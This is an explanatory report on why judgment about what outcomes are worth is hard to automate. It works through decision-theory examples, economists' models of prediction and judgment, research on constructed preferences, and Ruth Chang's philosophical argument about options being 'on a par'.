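# Why judgment and value trade-offs are hard to automate, and whether they can be learned from feedback

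## What judgment means here and why its automation is disputed

Judgment is the part of a decision in which someone settles what outcomes are worth and which goals to pursue. A hospital board uses judgment when it weighs shorter waiting times against longer consultations, as does a family weighing a better school against a longer journey. Computers have long handled other parts of decisions, such as forecasting demand, and AI systems now write software and run experiments towards goals that people give them. People disagree about whether machines can take over judgment too. Some think nobody can program or train a machine to do it, because nobody has settled what the competing goods are worth and the results of a choice appear too late for anyone to learn from them. Others think people learn judgment from experience and a machine can do the same.

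Whether judgment can be automated affects what people should do now. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) said that if AI will soon replace what people do, it may be sensible to build wealth before one's skills lose their value. If AI will instead amplify people, as Narayanan expects, this is a good time to build the skills that complement it, including taste and judgment.

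### Predicting, valuing and acting

Most decisions combine a prediction, a valuation and an action. When a patient has a bad knee, a surgeon can predict how likely an operation is to relieve the pain and how likely it is to cause a complication. The operation is the action. The valuation is a judgment about how much risk the relief is worth. Even perfect predictions don't settle that, and two patients with identical knees and odds can reasonably disagree about it.

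In this report, "judgment" means valuing outcomes and choosing goals. This is close to how the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) use the word in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*. In everyday speech, the word is used more loosely. Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, describe a student who uses AI to assess a vaccination strategy. The AI's recommendation is well organised but would almost certainly fail, because it overlooks unreliable refrigeration, intermittent electricity and low public trust. They call this a failure of contextual judgment. On the narrower definition it is mostly a failure of prediction, because the vaccines would spoil regardless of what anyone valued. Judgment would be needed if someone had to choose between supplying many people in the city and supplying a few in remote villages.

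The distinction matters because machines have become very good at prediction. *AI is not magic*, from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, argues that the other elements of a decision become more valuable as machine prediction improves. That holds only while machines cannot also supply those elements.

### A choice with a missing number

In a hypothetical case, the lead of a software team has time next quarter for only one of two projects. A new feature would bring in $400,000 a year. Repairs to the underlying system would prevent 40 hours of outages a year. Both projects take the same amount of work, and their benefits last equally long.

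If an hour of outage costs the company *c* dollars, the repairs are worth 40 × *c* dollars a year. That is more than the feature's $400,000 only if *c* is more than $10,000. If an hour costs $6,000, the feature is worth $160,000 a year more than the repairs, but if it costs $15,000, the repairs are worth $200,000 a year more than the feature.

The number *c* is a trade-off weight, which is how much of one good (here, revenue) a decision-maker would give up for one unit of another (here, an hour of working service). *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) lists 12 mistakes people frequently make in setting such weights, so the difficulty is older than current AI systems. Given *c*, the lead could write an objective function, a rule that gives every outcome a single number for a person or machine to maximize. The rule here would be revenue minus *c* times the hours of outage,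 and a spreadsheet could calculate which option scores highest.

But nobody at the company knows *c*. Customers who lose patience with the outages leave only when their contracts come up for renewal 18 months later. Their departure is a deferred effect, a consequence that nobody can observe until months or years after the decision. Meanwhile, the company's dashboard shows weekly sign-ups. Sign-ups are a metric, a quantity people measure as a stand-in for a goal, whether or not it matches the goal. The feature raises sign-ups and the repairs do not, so a lead who relies on the dashboard will choose the feature whether an outage hour costs $6,000 or $60,000. Real dashboards also tend to favor short-term results because, as *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019) points out, clicks and quarterly earnings are much easier to measure than long-term trust.

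*c* contains two unknowns. The first is a forecast of how many customers an hour of outage drives away and how much revenue goes with them, which can be measured starting in 18 months. The second is a valuation. An outage also wastes the customers' afternoon and wakes an engineer at three in the morning, and renewal figures can't determine how much the company ought to care about either. These unknowns are easy to confuse in an argument, but evidence that a machine can estimate lost revenue doesn't show that it can judge how much the engineer's sleep should count.

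Real firms face similar dilemmas. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running online services, explains that maximising stability slows new features and raises their cost, so that beyond some point more reliability makes a service worse for its users. To find that point, Google's engineers work with the owners of each product to turn business goals into explicit targets, a task the handbook calls "easier said than done".

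### The argument and the reply

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes three ways to automate a decision like the team lead's. People can write rules and have software apply them, as agencies do to determine eligibility for benefits. A model can learn to reproduce decisions that people made in the past, as essay-grading software does with teachers' marks. Or a model can learn to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower repays, and the institution can base its decision on the prediction.

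All learning needs feedback, meaning information about how good an earlier decision was that can change a later one. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, uses feedback particularly directly. The system repeatedly tries something, receives a numerical score and shifts towards whatever scored well. This works best on verifiable tasks, where someone can check the results quickly, easily and reliably. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. A sudoku has nearly all of these properties, but a new diet has few, since anyone can propose one in a sentence and it takes years to find out whether it helps.

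Some decisions are easier to verify than others, and the team lead's choice is among the hardest. The company's managers disagree about what a good plan is, and the first real result arrives after 18 months. The company can carry out only one plan at a time. Renewals depend on prices and competitors as well as outages, and nobody sees what the rejected project would have achieved.

The case against automation can then run as follows:

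1. The weights are unsettled. Nobody has fixed what an hour of outage costs, so nobody can write an objective function that ranks the two projects correctly.
2. The effects are deferred. Renewals come too late, and have too many other causes, to correct the decisions that the company makes in the meantime.
3. The metric omits part of the goal. Weekly sign-ups arrive soon enough to train on, but a system that learns from them learns to favour features even where outages cost more.
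4. A machine can get its judgment only from rules that people program or from feedback that trains it.
5. So neither programming nor training can supply the judgment.

People make the same argument wherever results are slow. A post on the forum LessWrong, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, reports a common version about scientific research, which is that even peer review often cannot show how much an idea will matter. On this view, people can judge an idea only by its real-world impact over time, and no clever substitute will work for training.

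The argument does not rule out learning by imitation. Suppose the company had records of several hundred such choices by leads whom everyone admires. A model could learn from those records without anyone stating *c* or waiting for a renewal. To reject this possibility, the sceptic would also have to assume that the admired leads contradict one another or relied on the same dashboard. Imitation can also fail in a subtler way, when a model matches people's judgments without applying their criteria. In the textbook chapter's example, an essay-grading model may match teachers' marks fairly well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which is no test of whether an essay is coherent or true.

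The reply starts from the people who already do this work:

1. Some team leads make these choices better than others, and many make them better after ten years than they did at first.
2. None of them started with the right weight in hand. They learned from past cases, from colleagues who objected and from customers who left, and this feedback was late, partial and noisy.
3. Feedback that can teach a person can teach a machine, provided that it reaches the machine in a usable form.
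4. So a machine can learn such judgment.

The sceptic's objection about delay applies to people too. If 18 months is too long for anyone to learn from, the veteran lead has not learned either, so there is no human skill that the machine lacks. If the veteran has learned, the delay does not make learning impossible. A machine might have the advantage, since a lead sees 40 quarters in ten years and a model could learn from the renewals of thousands of companies.

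A sceptic could still raise three objections. Experienced people may have become more confident without becoming more accurate. Much of what they learn from, such as a customer's tone on the telephone, is never recorded. And people may choose how much weight to give each value, and take responsibility for the choice, rather than discover the right weight. If so, there is no correct weight for feedback to reveal, even to a machine that has every record. The first two objections can be investigated, since they depend on what the records contain and how late feedback can arrive and still be useful.

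### Four claims that often run together

Someone who says that judgment resists automation may mean that it is hard to write down, hard to learn, or hard to check, or that machines should not exercise it. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Of the four claims, the claim that judgment is hard to write down has the best support. Rules fix in advance what will count, so they miss circumstances that their writers did not foresee. The textbook chapter describes an automated system for allocating caregivers that relied on a question about whether the applicant had any foot problems. An assessor recorded none because the applicant was an amputee. Developers of expert systems, an earlier generation of AI, tried to encode specialists' reasoning as explicit rules, and failed partly because people cannot always explain how they reason. But being hard to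 write down does not necessarily make judgment hard to learn. Developers later had success with a different approach, in which experts labeled examples instead of stating their rules and an algorithm found the pattern.

Whether judgment is hard to learn depends on how much useful feedback is available, and the delay and the faulty metric both reduce it. A company that makes four such choices a year and waits 18 months for each result gives a learner very little to go on. Pooling many companies' records would help with the forecast inside *c*, but it would help with the valuation only if the records also consistently showed what people cared about.

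Judgment can also be hard to check, so a machine could learn to choose well without its owners being able to tell. *Benchmarking Real Work*, another LessWrong post, calls a task fuzzy when it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to confirm that a clear goal has been met. The team lead faces both problems. Volume can also make checking hard. MIT Sloan's account of the paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes software reviewers who face more machine-written code than any individual can realistically audit, so the code often ships anyway. The post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* likens the usual split between easy and hard to verify tasks to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens, and one commenter there expects machines to take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the other hard ones.

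A task can also look uncheckable because early attempts at it are so poor. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 AI models, released over three years, tried to reproduce one published experiment. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed a simple pass-or-fail test, so the ability seemed to arrive all at once, but scoring against a list of 14 requirements showed that the models had been improving since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been almost nothing to grade. This is a fair warning against calling a task permanently uncheckable. However, the experiment had a known correct form, and nobody has a comparable list of requirements for judging what an engineer's sleep is worth.

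The objection that machines should not exercise judgment would apply even to a machine that chose perfectly. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) accept that algorithms might produce better outcomes, but argue that many policymakers overlook what is lost when machines replace human decision-makers. Šucha (2026), in *AI’s Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, wants public institutions to decide deliberately which judgement AI "must never quietly replace". Šucha argues that officials who hand over a task stop exercising the capacity needed to do it, and that the better the machine performs, the less anyone notices. Others care more about whether the people affected by a decision can question it and get an answer from someone responsible. No benchmark score can address that concern, but the concern is not a reason to doubt that a machine could learn to judge well.

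Who should decide is therefore partly a moral question. The two sides disagree on three factual questions about whether a machine could decide well.

The first question is whether records of long-run outcomes can train judgment. Companies, hospitals and governments have years of records of decisions and their results, but each record shows only the option someone chose, and that choice was one of many causes of what followed.

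Another question is whether experts agree enough for a model to learn from them. If ten seasoned leads split evenly between the feature and the repairs, a model that imitates them has no consistent answer to learn. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a study in which AI safety researchers compared research proposals and discussed their disagreements. The paper reports only 77% human agreement with the resulting labels, even though the study kept only judgments the researchers felt sure of.

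The last question is whether AI's rapid progress on checkable tasks carries over to judgment. *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) puts AI just a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can teach AI to choose which problems to work on. The answer could make a large difference to forecasts of AI progress. The model in *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong writer ronbodkin (2026), predicts that AI will outperform the top human experts in June 2027 if the skill of telling real value from good test results improves as fast as the more checkable part of research taste, and in February 2029 if it improves at a sixth of that rate.

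## The case that someone must first decide what outcomes are worth

The sceptic's argument starts from the problem that nobody has settled how to weigh the possible outcomes. Economists usually avoid this by assuming that people know how good each possible result would be, even though they don't know which one will happen. Agrawal and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their model someone has to work out what results are worth, the work takes time, and only a person can do it.

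### The cost of insulting a customer

One example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent, it would know what to do. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it would be to refuse an honest payment or approve a fraudulent one.

Suppose that approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank *L* dollars, that refusing an honest customer costs it *C* dollars, and that correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of fraud is *p*, approving costs *p* × *L* on average and declining costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. Declining is cheaper when

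*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

With *L* at $500, the threshold is 4.8% if *C* is $25 and 16.7% if *C* is $100. Approving a payment with a 10% chance of fraud costs $50 on average. Declining it costs an average of $22.50 if an insulted customer costs $25, and $90 if an insulted customer costs $100. The same forecast therefore favors declining the payment in the first case and approving it in the second, and a better fraud detector will not show which value of *C* is right.

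A better detector makes *C* matter less often, because it moves more payments towards 0% or 100% and away from the band between 4.8% and 16.7%, where the two values of *C* lead to different decisions. With a perfect detector, the bank would never need *C*. But that works only because everyone agrees what to do with a payment once they know whether it is honest. The team lead choosing between a feature and repairs would need a weight even with perfect forecasts.

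*C*, like the number missing from the introduction, combines a forecast with a value judgment. The bank must predict how many refused customers will close their accounts and decide how much it should mind embarrassing someone in front of a supermarket queue.

### Judgment as slow, costly thought

The general model has a safe action, whose payoff is always *S*, and a risky action, whose payoff is either a high amount *R* or a low amount *r*. The world can be in one of two states. The decision-maker doesn't know which state will occur or what the risky action's payoff would be in either one, and uses prediction to learn the state and judgment to learn the payoffs. In the paper's notation, judgment is the work of discovering the payoff function *u*(*x*, *θ*), the value of taking action *x* in state *θ*.

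Suppose there are two possible states, one with a 60% probability and the other with 40%. The safe action is worth 7, and the risky action is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 in each state. Someone who knows nothing more should choose the safe action, because the risky one is worth only 5 on average.

Perfect prediction alone doesn't raise the average payoff here, because a person who knows which state has arrived still can't tell whether the risky action yields 10 or 0 in it. Judgment alone, if it took no effort, would raise the average from 7 to 7.75, because a quarter of the time the risky action is best in both states and the person can take it without a forecast. Adding perfect prediction to that judgment would raise the average to 8.5.

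Judgment takes time, though. In the model, a person who thinks about one state has some chance of working out its payoff in each period, and otherwise has to try again in the next. Suppose the chance of success is 50% per period and each period of delay reduces the payoff by a tenth. Without prediction, the best plan that involves any thinking averages 6.82, so the person does better by taking the safe 7. With prediction, they can think only about the state that will actually occur, which raises the average to 7.73 and makes judgment worthwhile. Economists call two goods complements when more of one raises the value of the other, as prediction does for judgment here.

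For quick thinkers the relationship reverses, and better prediction lowers the value of better judgment. With these numbers, once the chance of success per period passes about 62%, a person without a forecast finds it worthwhile to think about one state and then, if the risky action looks best there, about the other. Faster thought helps at both stages, but it helps less with a forecast because there is only one state to think about. Below about 32%, thinking is too slow to be worthwhile even with a perfect forecast. In their abstract, Agrawal and colleagues describe prediction and judgment as complements provided judgment is "not too difficult", which leaves out the case where judgment is so easy that prediction partly replaces it.

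How better prediction affects the value of judgment also depends on what people are judging. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) separates the ability to spot hidden opportunities from the ability to spot hidden costs. For example, a publisher might have to choose between reprinting an old favorite and taking a chance on a new novel. Without a sales forecast, the publisher reprints the favorite unless an editor sees something special in the novel. If a forecast shows that the novel will sell, the publisher will choose it without that editor's help, but an editor could still change the decision by noticing that the book would deeply embarrass the firm's most profitable author. Better prediction therefore makes the ability to spot hidden opportunities less valuable and the ability to spot hidden costs more valuable.

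Some studies of people working with AI loosely fit this picture. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised call-center agents' productivity by 14% on average and by 34% for novice and low-skilled agents. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, explain the gap by saying that skilled agents had mainly been better at predicting the right reply, which the software now did for everyone. The results were different in a university debating competition, where Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants. It made weaker debaters clearer, while it improved stronger debaters' credibility and refutations. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, suggest that AI replaced the skill of putting an argument into words and made judgment more valuable. That may be right, but neither study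 measured judgment separately, and skill at refutation is not obviously the same as knowing what outcomes are worth.

### Too many situations to think through

Two states are manageable, but real decisions have many more, and each needs its own valuation. In a radiology example from Agrawal and colleagues, a machine gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. A doctor still has to value both a biopsy and doing nothing in each of the three cases, which makes six valuations for one scan. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient would produce 1,024 possible situations, most of them so rare that thinking about them in advance would hardly ever be useful.

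People cope by following a default that works tolerably well on average. Prediction lets them do better by identifying which situation they are in, so they can think about that one. As machines learn to recognize more situations, people have more judgments to make. The European's *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI* reports that the same economists, in their later book *Power and Prediction*, expect AI to move organizations from catch-all rules to customized decisions.

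Agrawal and colleagues speculate from their model that machines will handle the most common and the rarest situations, rather than just the simple ones. People already know the best response to common situations and can program it. In the rarest, nobody can tell what is going on, so software can apply the default as well as anyone. That leaves people the situations in between, which a machine can identify but for which nobody has yet worked out a response. Even these may become fewer, since each judgment people make in them gives someone a chance to study and program it.

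People may also hand over decisions that they could have improved. In Agrawal and colleagues' companion model, one person oversees many kinds of decision, and the more kinds they watch, the worse they judge each one. For example, a bank manager responsible for both mortgages and overdrafts could improve almost any overdraft decision with a minute's attention, but that would take attention away from the mortgages, where oversights cost more. It therefore makes sense for the manager to leave overdrafts to the software. The manager is still formally in charge of them, but the software has what the economists call real authority.

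If high-stakes cases become more common, the manager should concentrate on fewer kinds of decision, which leaves the machine with real authority over more of them. So when a company announces that software now makes some class of decisions, this may show only that its managers had something more important to look at.

### A discussant's objection to big data

In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, published alongside the model, the economist Prat (2019) calls the usual assumption that decision-makers know their payoffs "highly unrealistic". Prat takes a firmer position than the original paper on what follows from this, describing judgment as a problem "that cannot be solved through the analysis of big data".

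Prat's example is university admissions. An algorithm can learn from past students' records to predict an applicant's grades, though the university has grades only for applicants who were admitted and enrolled. But the university wants graduates who become inspiring, successful and ethical people and who add to its reputation and finances. Grades are probably connected to these outcomes, but nobody is sure how. Prat thinks university leaders will have to investigate the connection with theory and qualitative research rather than AI.

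Part of this is a forecasting problem. How grades relate to later careers is a question of fact, and a university with 40 years of alumni records could partly answer it. But the university could not learn from those records how to weigh one inspiring schoolteacher against one generous banker. The valuation problem Prat identifies is therefore real, but smaller than it appears in the example.

Prat also points out that people react to algorithms. Fraudsters change the details they give, and university applicants hire consultants to learn what admissions offices reward. A bank that changes its fraud detector will face different frauds, and it has no data on frauds that nobody has tried yet. That makes payoffs harder to estimate, although it makes prediction harder too.

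### Asking people for their weights

If no machine can find *C*, the bank could ask its managers for it. Decision analysts have asked people such questions for decades. Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, explains how to split a decision into objectives, score each option on each objective, and find the weights by asking which exchanges would leave the decision-maker no better or worse off. In the simplest case, an option's value is the sum of its weighted scores. This formula is valid only if the decision-maker's trade-offs between any two objectives don't depend on how the option scores on the others.

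Swing weighting is a popular way to get the numbers. The team lead imagines the worst possible plan on both counts, with no new revenue and 40 hours of outages a year. The analyst asks which improvement, or swing, the lead would make first: raising revenue from zero to $400,000 or cutting outages from 40 hours to zero. The chosen swing gets 100 points, and the lead scores the other against it. If revenue gets 100 and outages get 60, avoiding 40 hours of outages is worth 60% of $400,000. That is $240,000, or $6,000 an hour. If outages get 100 and revenue gets 67, avoiding an hour of outages is worth about $15,000.

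Analysts ask about swings because no one can usefully answer "How important is reliability?" without knowing how much reliability is at stake. Suppose the worst plan would cause only 20 hours of outages. The outage swing is now half as big, so its score should fall from 60 to 30. A lead who still says 60 is valuing those 20 hours at $240,000, or $12,000 an hour. That is enough to switch the original decision from the feature to the repairs, even though only the list of options has changed. In experiments published in 1993, von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes.

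The method also assumes that some set of numbers could express the lead's values, which some philosophers deny.

### Weights that people make up when asked

A patient analyst could correct range effects if they come from carelessness, but other findings are harder to explain that way. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the bet they were more likely to win but put a higher price on the other one. Their preference depended on whether the experimenters asked them to choose or to name a price.

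Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found the same thing in 1988 with a trade-off much like those governments face. One road-safety program would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 casualties. Another would cost $12 million and leave 570. The first would cost an extra $43 million and prevent 70 more casualties, or about $600,000 for each one. When people chose between the programs, about two-thirds picked the more expensive one. Other participants saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Fewer than one in twenty gave an answer that implied the more expensive program was worth the extra money.

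These people value preventing a casualty at more than $600,000 when they choose between options, and at less when they fill in a blank. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question makes prominent, rather than recalling a value they already hold. If they are right, a manager at the bank may have no existing value of *C* for a consultant or a machine to extract.

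This is awkward both for people who want to automate judgment and for people who want to keep it human, since the manager has no better access to the true *C* than the software has. Decision analysts respond by asking people for the weights in several ways, showing them where their answers conflict, and letting them resolve the conflicts. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote in 1993 that such work is more like architecture than archaeology. The resulting weights are decided rather than discovered, which is a good reason to think that someone has to decide them. That leaves open whether someone has to decide afresh every time.

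### Predicting the next judgment

The reply is that nobody has to set these values in advance. Suppose the bank's managers rule on a few thousand doubtful payments, and usually approve when the chance of fraud is below 11% and decline when it is above. With *L* at $500, they are acting as though wrongly declining a payment costs the bank about $62, even if none of them has ever stated or thought of that figure. A machine can learn the pattern and predict how the managers would rule on the next payment.

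Agrawal and colleagues, the economists who built the model, make this reply themselves in the conclusion of their companion paper. They observe that when a person overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the intervention becomes data. With enough interventions, the machine can learn to predict when such costs arise, and prediction replaces judgment. They also suggest designing machines to elicit more human judgments to learn from.

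In their 2018 book, *Prediction Machines*, the chapter *The Value of Judgment* argues that "Only humans" provide judgment, because only they can express how much they want one result compared with another. The next chapter, *Predicting Judgment*, discusses self-driving cars. Good drivers brake gently for their passengers' comfort, but driving involves thousands of decisions like that, far too many to program one by one, so engineers train the cars instead. The two chapters are consistent if people supply the original values and machines learn to apply them to new cases. In a blog review of the book, Bayesian Investor (2019) went further, expecting that with far more data and computing power, AI could eventually automate most judgment by predicting what a person would say after analyzing the question.

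People are now trying this on subtle work. Every's *Can AI Learn Good Judgment?* (2026) describes a media company's attempt to train an AI copy editor on one human editor's past suggestions.

Agrawal and colleagues also listed some limits. A machine may never see enough examples of a rare event, and privacy rules may keep relevant facts from it. It also needs people willing to teach it, and employees who suspect they are training their replacements have a reason to teach it badly. These are serious obstacles in particular workplaces, but none of them implies that judgment itself is unlearnable.

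Constructed preferences create a deeper difficulty for the reply. A model trained on the answers of people who chose between the road-safety programs would rank the expensive program higher, while a model trained on the answers of people who filled in the blank would rank the cheap one higher. Each model could predict its own group's next answer very accurately, so someone would still have to choose between them on grounds other than accuracy.

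A similar problem comes up when patients can't say what they want. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* discusses a proposed tool that would predict from data what an incapacitated patient would choose. Its designers mean it as a voluntary aid, but the article raises the concern that doctors will feel bound by the prediction, because courts give priority to what the patient would have chosen, even when the family remembers the patient differently. Better data might make the tool more accurate, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give its prediction relative to the family's view.

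### How the 2018 remark has aged

Agrawal and colleagues justified leaving judgment to people by writing that there was "no current way for an AI to impute a utility function", beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments. A utility function here is an objective function that expresses a person's own preferences.

That no longer describes the technology accurately. AI developers now routinely fit models to people's choices between pairs of answers and use those models to score answers that no person has rated. The economists' view has shifted too. In their July 2025 paper, Agrawal and colleagues write that generative AI "provides aspects of both types of judgment", meaning opportunity judgment (noticing that something could be improved) and payoff judgment (knowing what to do in a given situation). Their definition of payoff judgment is broader than it was in 2018. Their example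 is a doctor who can find a treatment for a diagnosed disease. That takes medical knowledge more than a view about what health is worth, so an AI system could be excellent at it without valuing anything.

The same paper still argues against full automation. An automated system relies on judgment that someone specified beforehand, whereas a person can adapt to the case at hand, so better tools make it harder for full automation to outperform a person who uses them. But the paper's model assumes that the machine's judgment can at best equal the person's. It also assumes that the machine can't adjust to circumstances, which is a poor description of systems that people can brief on each case. The conclusion may hold in some fields, but a model built on these assumptions isn't evidence for it.

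In the interview *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), Agrawal maintains that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) takes the opposite view of business decisions and argues that AI is already proving the sceptics wrong.

The second half of the 2018 remark, that the utility function "resides with humans", has held up better. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports a demonstration by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School. When asked to take the perspective of a health insurer's representative, GPT-4 produced a scientifically grounded case for denying care to a patient. When it was given a different perspective on the same patient and facts, its advice changed. The model could supply several valuations, and the person who wrote the instructions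 picked one.

That raises the question of who decides what outcomes are worth. In *Book review*, a discussion of a textbook by Gans, Kasy (2026) notes that machine learning always starts from an objective that someone has specified, and argues that economists pay too little attention to conflicts over it. Social media companies design their algorithms to maximize engagement and advertising revenue, while the public may care more about democracy and mental health. Kasy doubts that better judgment by the companies' engineers would resolve this conflict, because the disagreement is about whose objectives the algorithms should serve. The bank has the same problem on a small scale, since its customers would probably consider insulting a customer a worse outcome than its managers do.

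## The case that some values cannot be put on one scale

Agrawal and colleagues assume that someone who thinks for long enough can work out what each result is worth. Some philosophers doubt that there is always an answer. Isaiah Berlin held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Berlin's view to AI and concludes that the correct weights don't exist. If so, more thought or data won't reveal how to weight these values in an objective function.

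Berlin's claim is broad, and it is hard to use it to decide any particular choice. In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) makes a more exact argument using only two options and a small sum of money.

### Two careers and $1,000

Someone is choosing between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher. Law pays better, philosophy is more absorbing, and after a lot of thought the person judges that neither is the better career. Perhaps they are equally good. Chang tests that idea by adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary:

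1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other, and the $1,000 would settle the choice. It doesn't, so they are not equally good.
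5. So the legal career is not better than the philosophical one, not worse, and not equally good.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Ronald de Sousa introduced a version in 1974, and Joseph Raz and others later used it to argue that some options can't be compared at all.

A critic could say that the person has misjudged these two careers, so Chang also gives a version that doesn't depend on any particular pair. It considers the legal career at a series of salaries, each a dollar higher than the last. At a very low salary the legal career is worse than philosophy, and at a very high one it is better. It is hard to believe that a single dollar could take it from worse to better, so there must be a salary in between at which it is neither. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then 50 cents more would make the legal career better and 50 cents less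 would make it worse, and a single dollar would again take it from worse to better.

### Comparable but not ranked

Raz would say that the two careers are incomparable. Chang thinks they can be compared, and her argument uses Mozart and Michelangelo. She supposes that neither is more creative than the other and that they aren't equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one named Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi, so they can be compared. Chang finds it implausible that one tiny improvement could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. She therefore moves back up the line one sculptor at a time and concludes that Mozart is comparable with all of them, including Michelangelo.

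Chang admits an exception. Suppose people count one situation as better than another only if someone gains and nobody loses. If two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one situation, and 9 and 10 in another, this rule gives no way to rank the situations. If the 9 in the second situation rises to 10, that situation becomes better than the first, so a small change makes an incomparable pair comparable. The argument therefore covers only goods that people can balance against each other, as they balance salary against interesting work.

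If both arguments succeed, two options can be related in a fourth way, which Chang calls being on a par. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) explains parity through the size and direction of the difference between two options. When one option is better, the difference has a size and favors that option. When they are equally good, the size is zero. When they are on a par, the size is greater than zero but the difference favors neither. For example, two student essays can both deserve a B but be good in very different ways.

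Parity differs from incommensurability, which for Chang means only that two goods have no common unit. Nobody can say how many slices of apple pie a lifetime's achievement is worth, yet the achievement is plainly better. So even if Berlin is right that different values have no common measure, not every choice between them is hard.

### Why no single function fits

An objective function assigns each option a number, so it always ranks two options or ties them. The corresponding condition on preferences, called completeness, is that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

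Let *U* be the score. Since neither career is better, *U*(law) must equal *U*(philosophy). Since the raise is an improvement, *U*(law + $1,000) must be greater than *U*(law). Then *U*(law + $1,000) is greater than *U*(philosophy), which contradicts step 3. Changing the weights or using a more elaborate formula won't help, because the contradiction depends only on the order of the numbers.

A set of functions can represent what one function cannot. The rule is that one option counts as better only if no function in the set scores it lower and at least one scores it higher. Suppose the person thinks it reasonable to give interest twice the weight of money, and also reasonable to do the reverse:

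| Career | Money | Interest | Money + 2 × interest | 2 × money + interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Law with a raise | 8.5 | 4 | 16.5 | 21 |
| Philosophy | 4 | 8 | 20 | 16 |

Both functions score law higher with the raise than without it, but one ranks both versions of law above philosophy and the other ranks both below it. This split remains as long as law scores between 6 and 12 on money. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) suggests building AI agents with several such scoring models, so that an agent prefers one option to another only when every model ranks it higher. Wang borrows the idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury whose members each hold a permissible ranking.

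Chang thinks a ranking with gaps still leaves something out, because a gap could mean either that two options are on a par or that they are incomparable. The difference hardly matters for selecting options, but it may affect what someone should do about the gap.

A set of functions also shows which choices a machine could still make, namely those on which all the functions agree. The team lead in the introduction should choose the repairs only if an hour of outage costs more than $10,000. If the company regards any figure from $6,000 to $15,000 as reasonable, the choice is hard because some reasonable figures favor the repairs and others favor the feature. If the reasonable range is $6,000 to $9,000, every figure is below $10,000, so software can choose the feature without anyone settling on one number. The small-improvement argument shows that such ranges exist, but not how wide they are.

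### What a weighted sum misses

Many automated systems use a weighted sum as their objective function. As Wang describes, the software that plans a self-driving car's path typically adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, staying in lane and energy use, and engineers set the weights by trying them in test scenarios. Nobody claims that the resulting weights are a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk.

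Even when preferences are complete, weighted sums can also rule out an option that someone could sensibly prefer. Suppose a town council is choosing among three plans and scores each for its library and its clinic. One plan scores (10, 0), another (0, 10) and the third (4, 4). If the library gets weight *w* and the clinic gets 1 − *w*, the weighted sums are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. Whatever *w* is, one of the first two sums is at least 5, so the third plan never has the highest sum. Yet neither of the other plans beats it on both goods, and a council could sensibly prefer a modest library and a modest clinic to an excellent library with no clinic, or the reverse.

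A weighted sum fails here because each extra point on a given score adds the same amount, however many points the plan already has. Multiplying the two scores instead gives 0, 0 and 16, which ranks the third plan first. Adding their square roots also works, giving about 3.2, 3.2 and 4. The example therefore counts only against weighted sums, whereas parity counts against any single objective function, whatever its formula.

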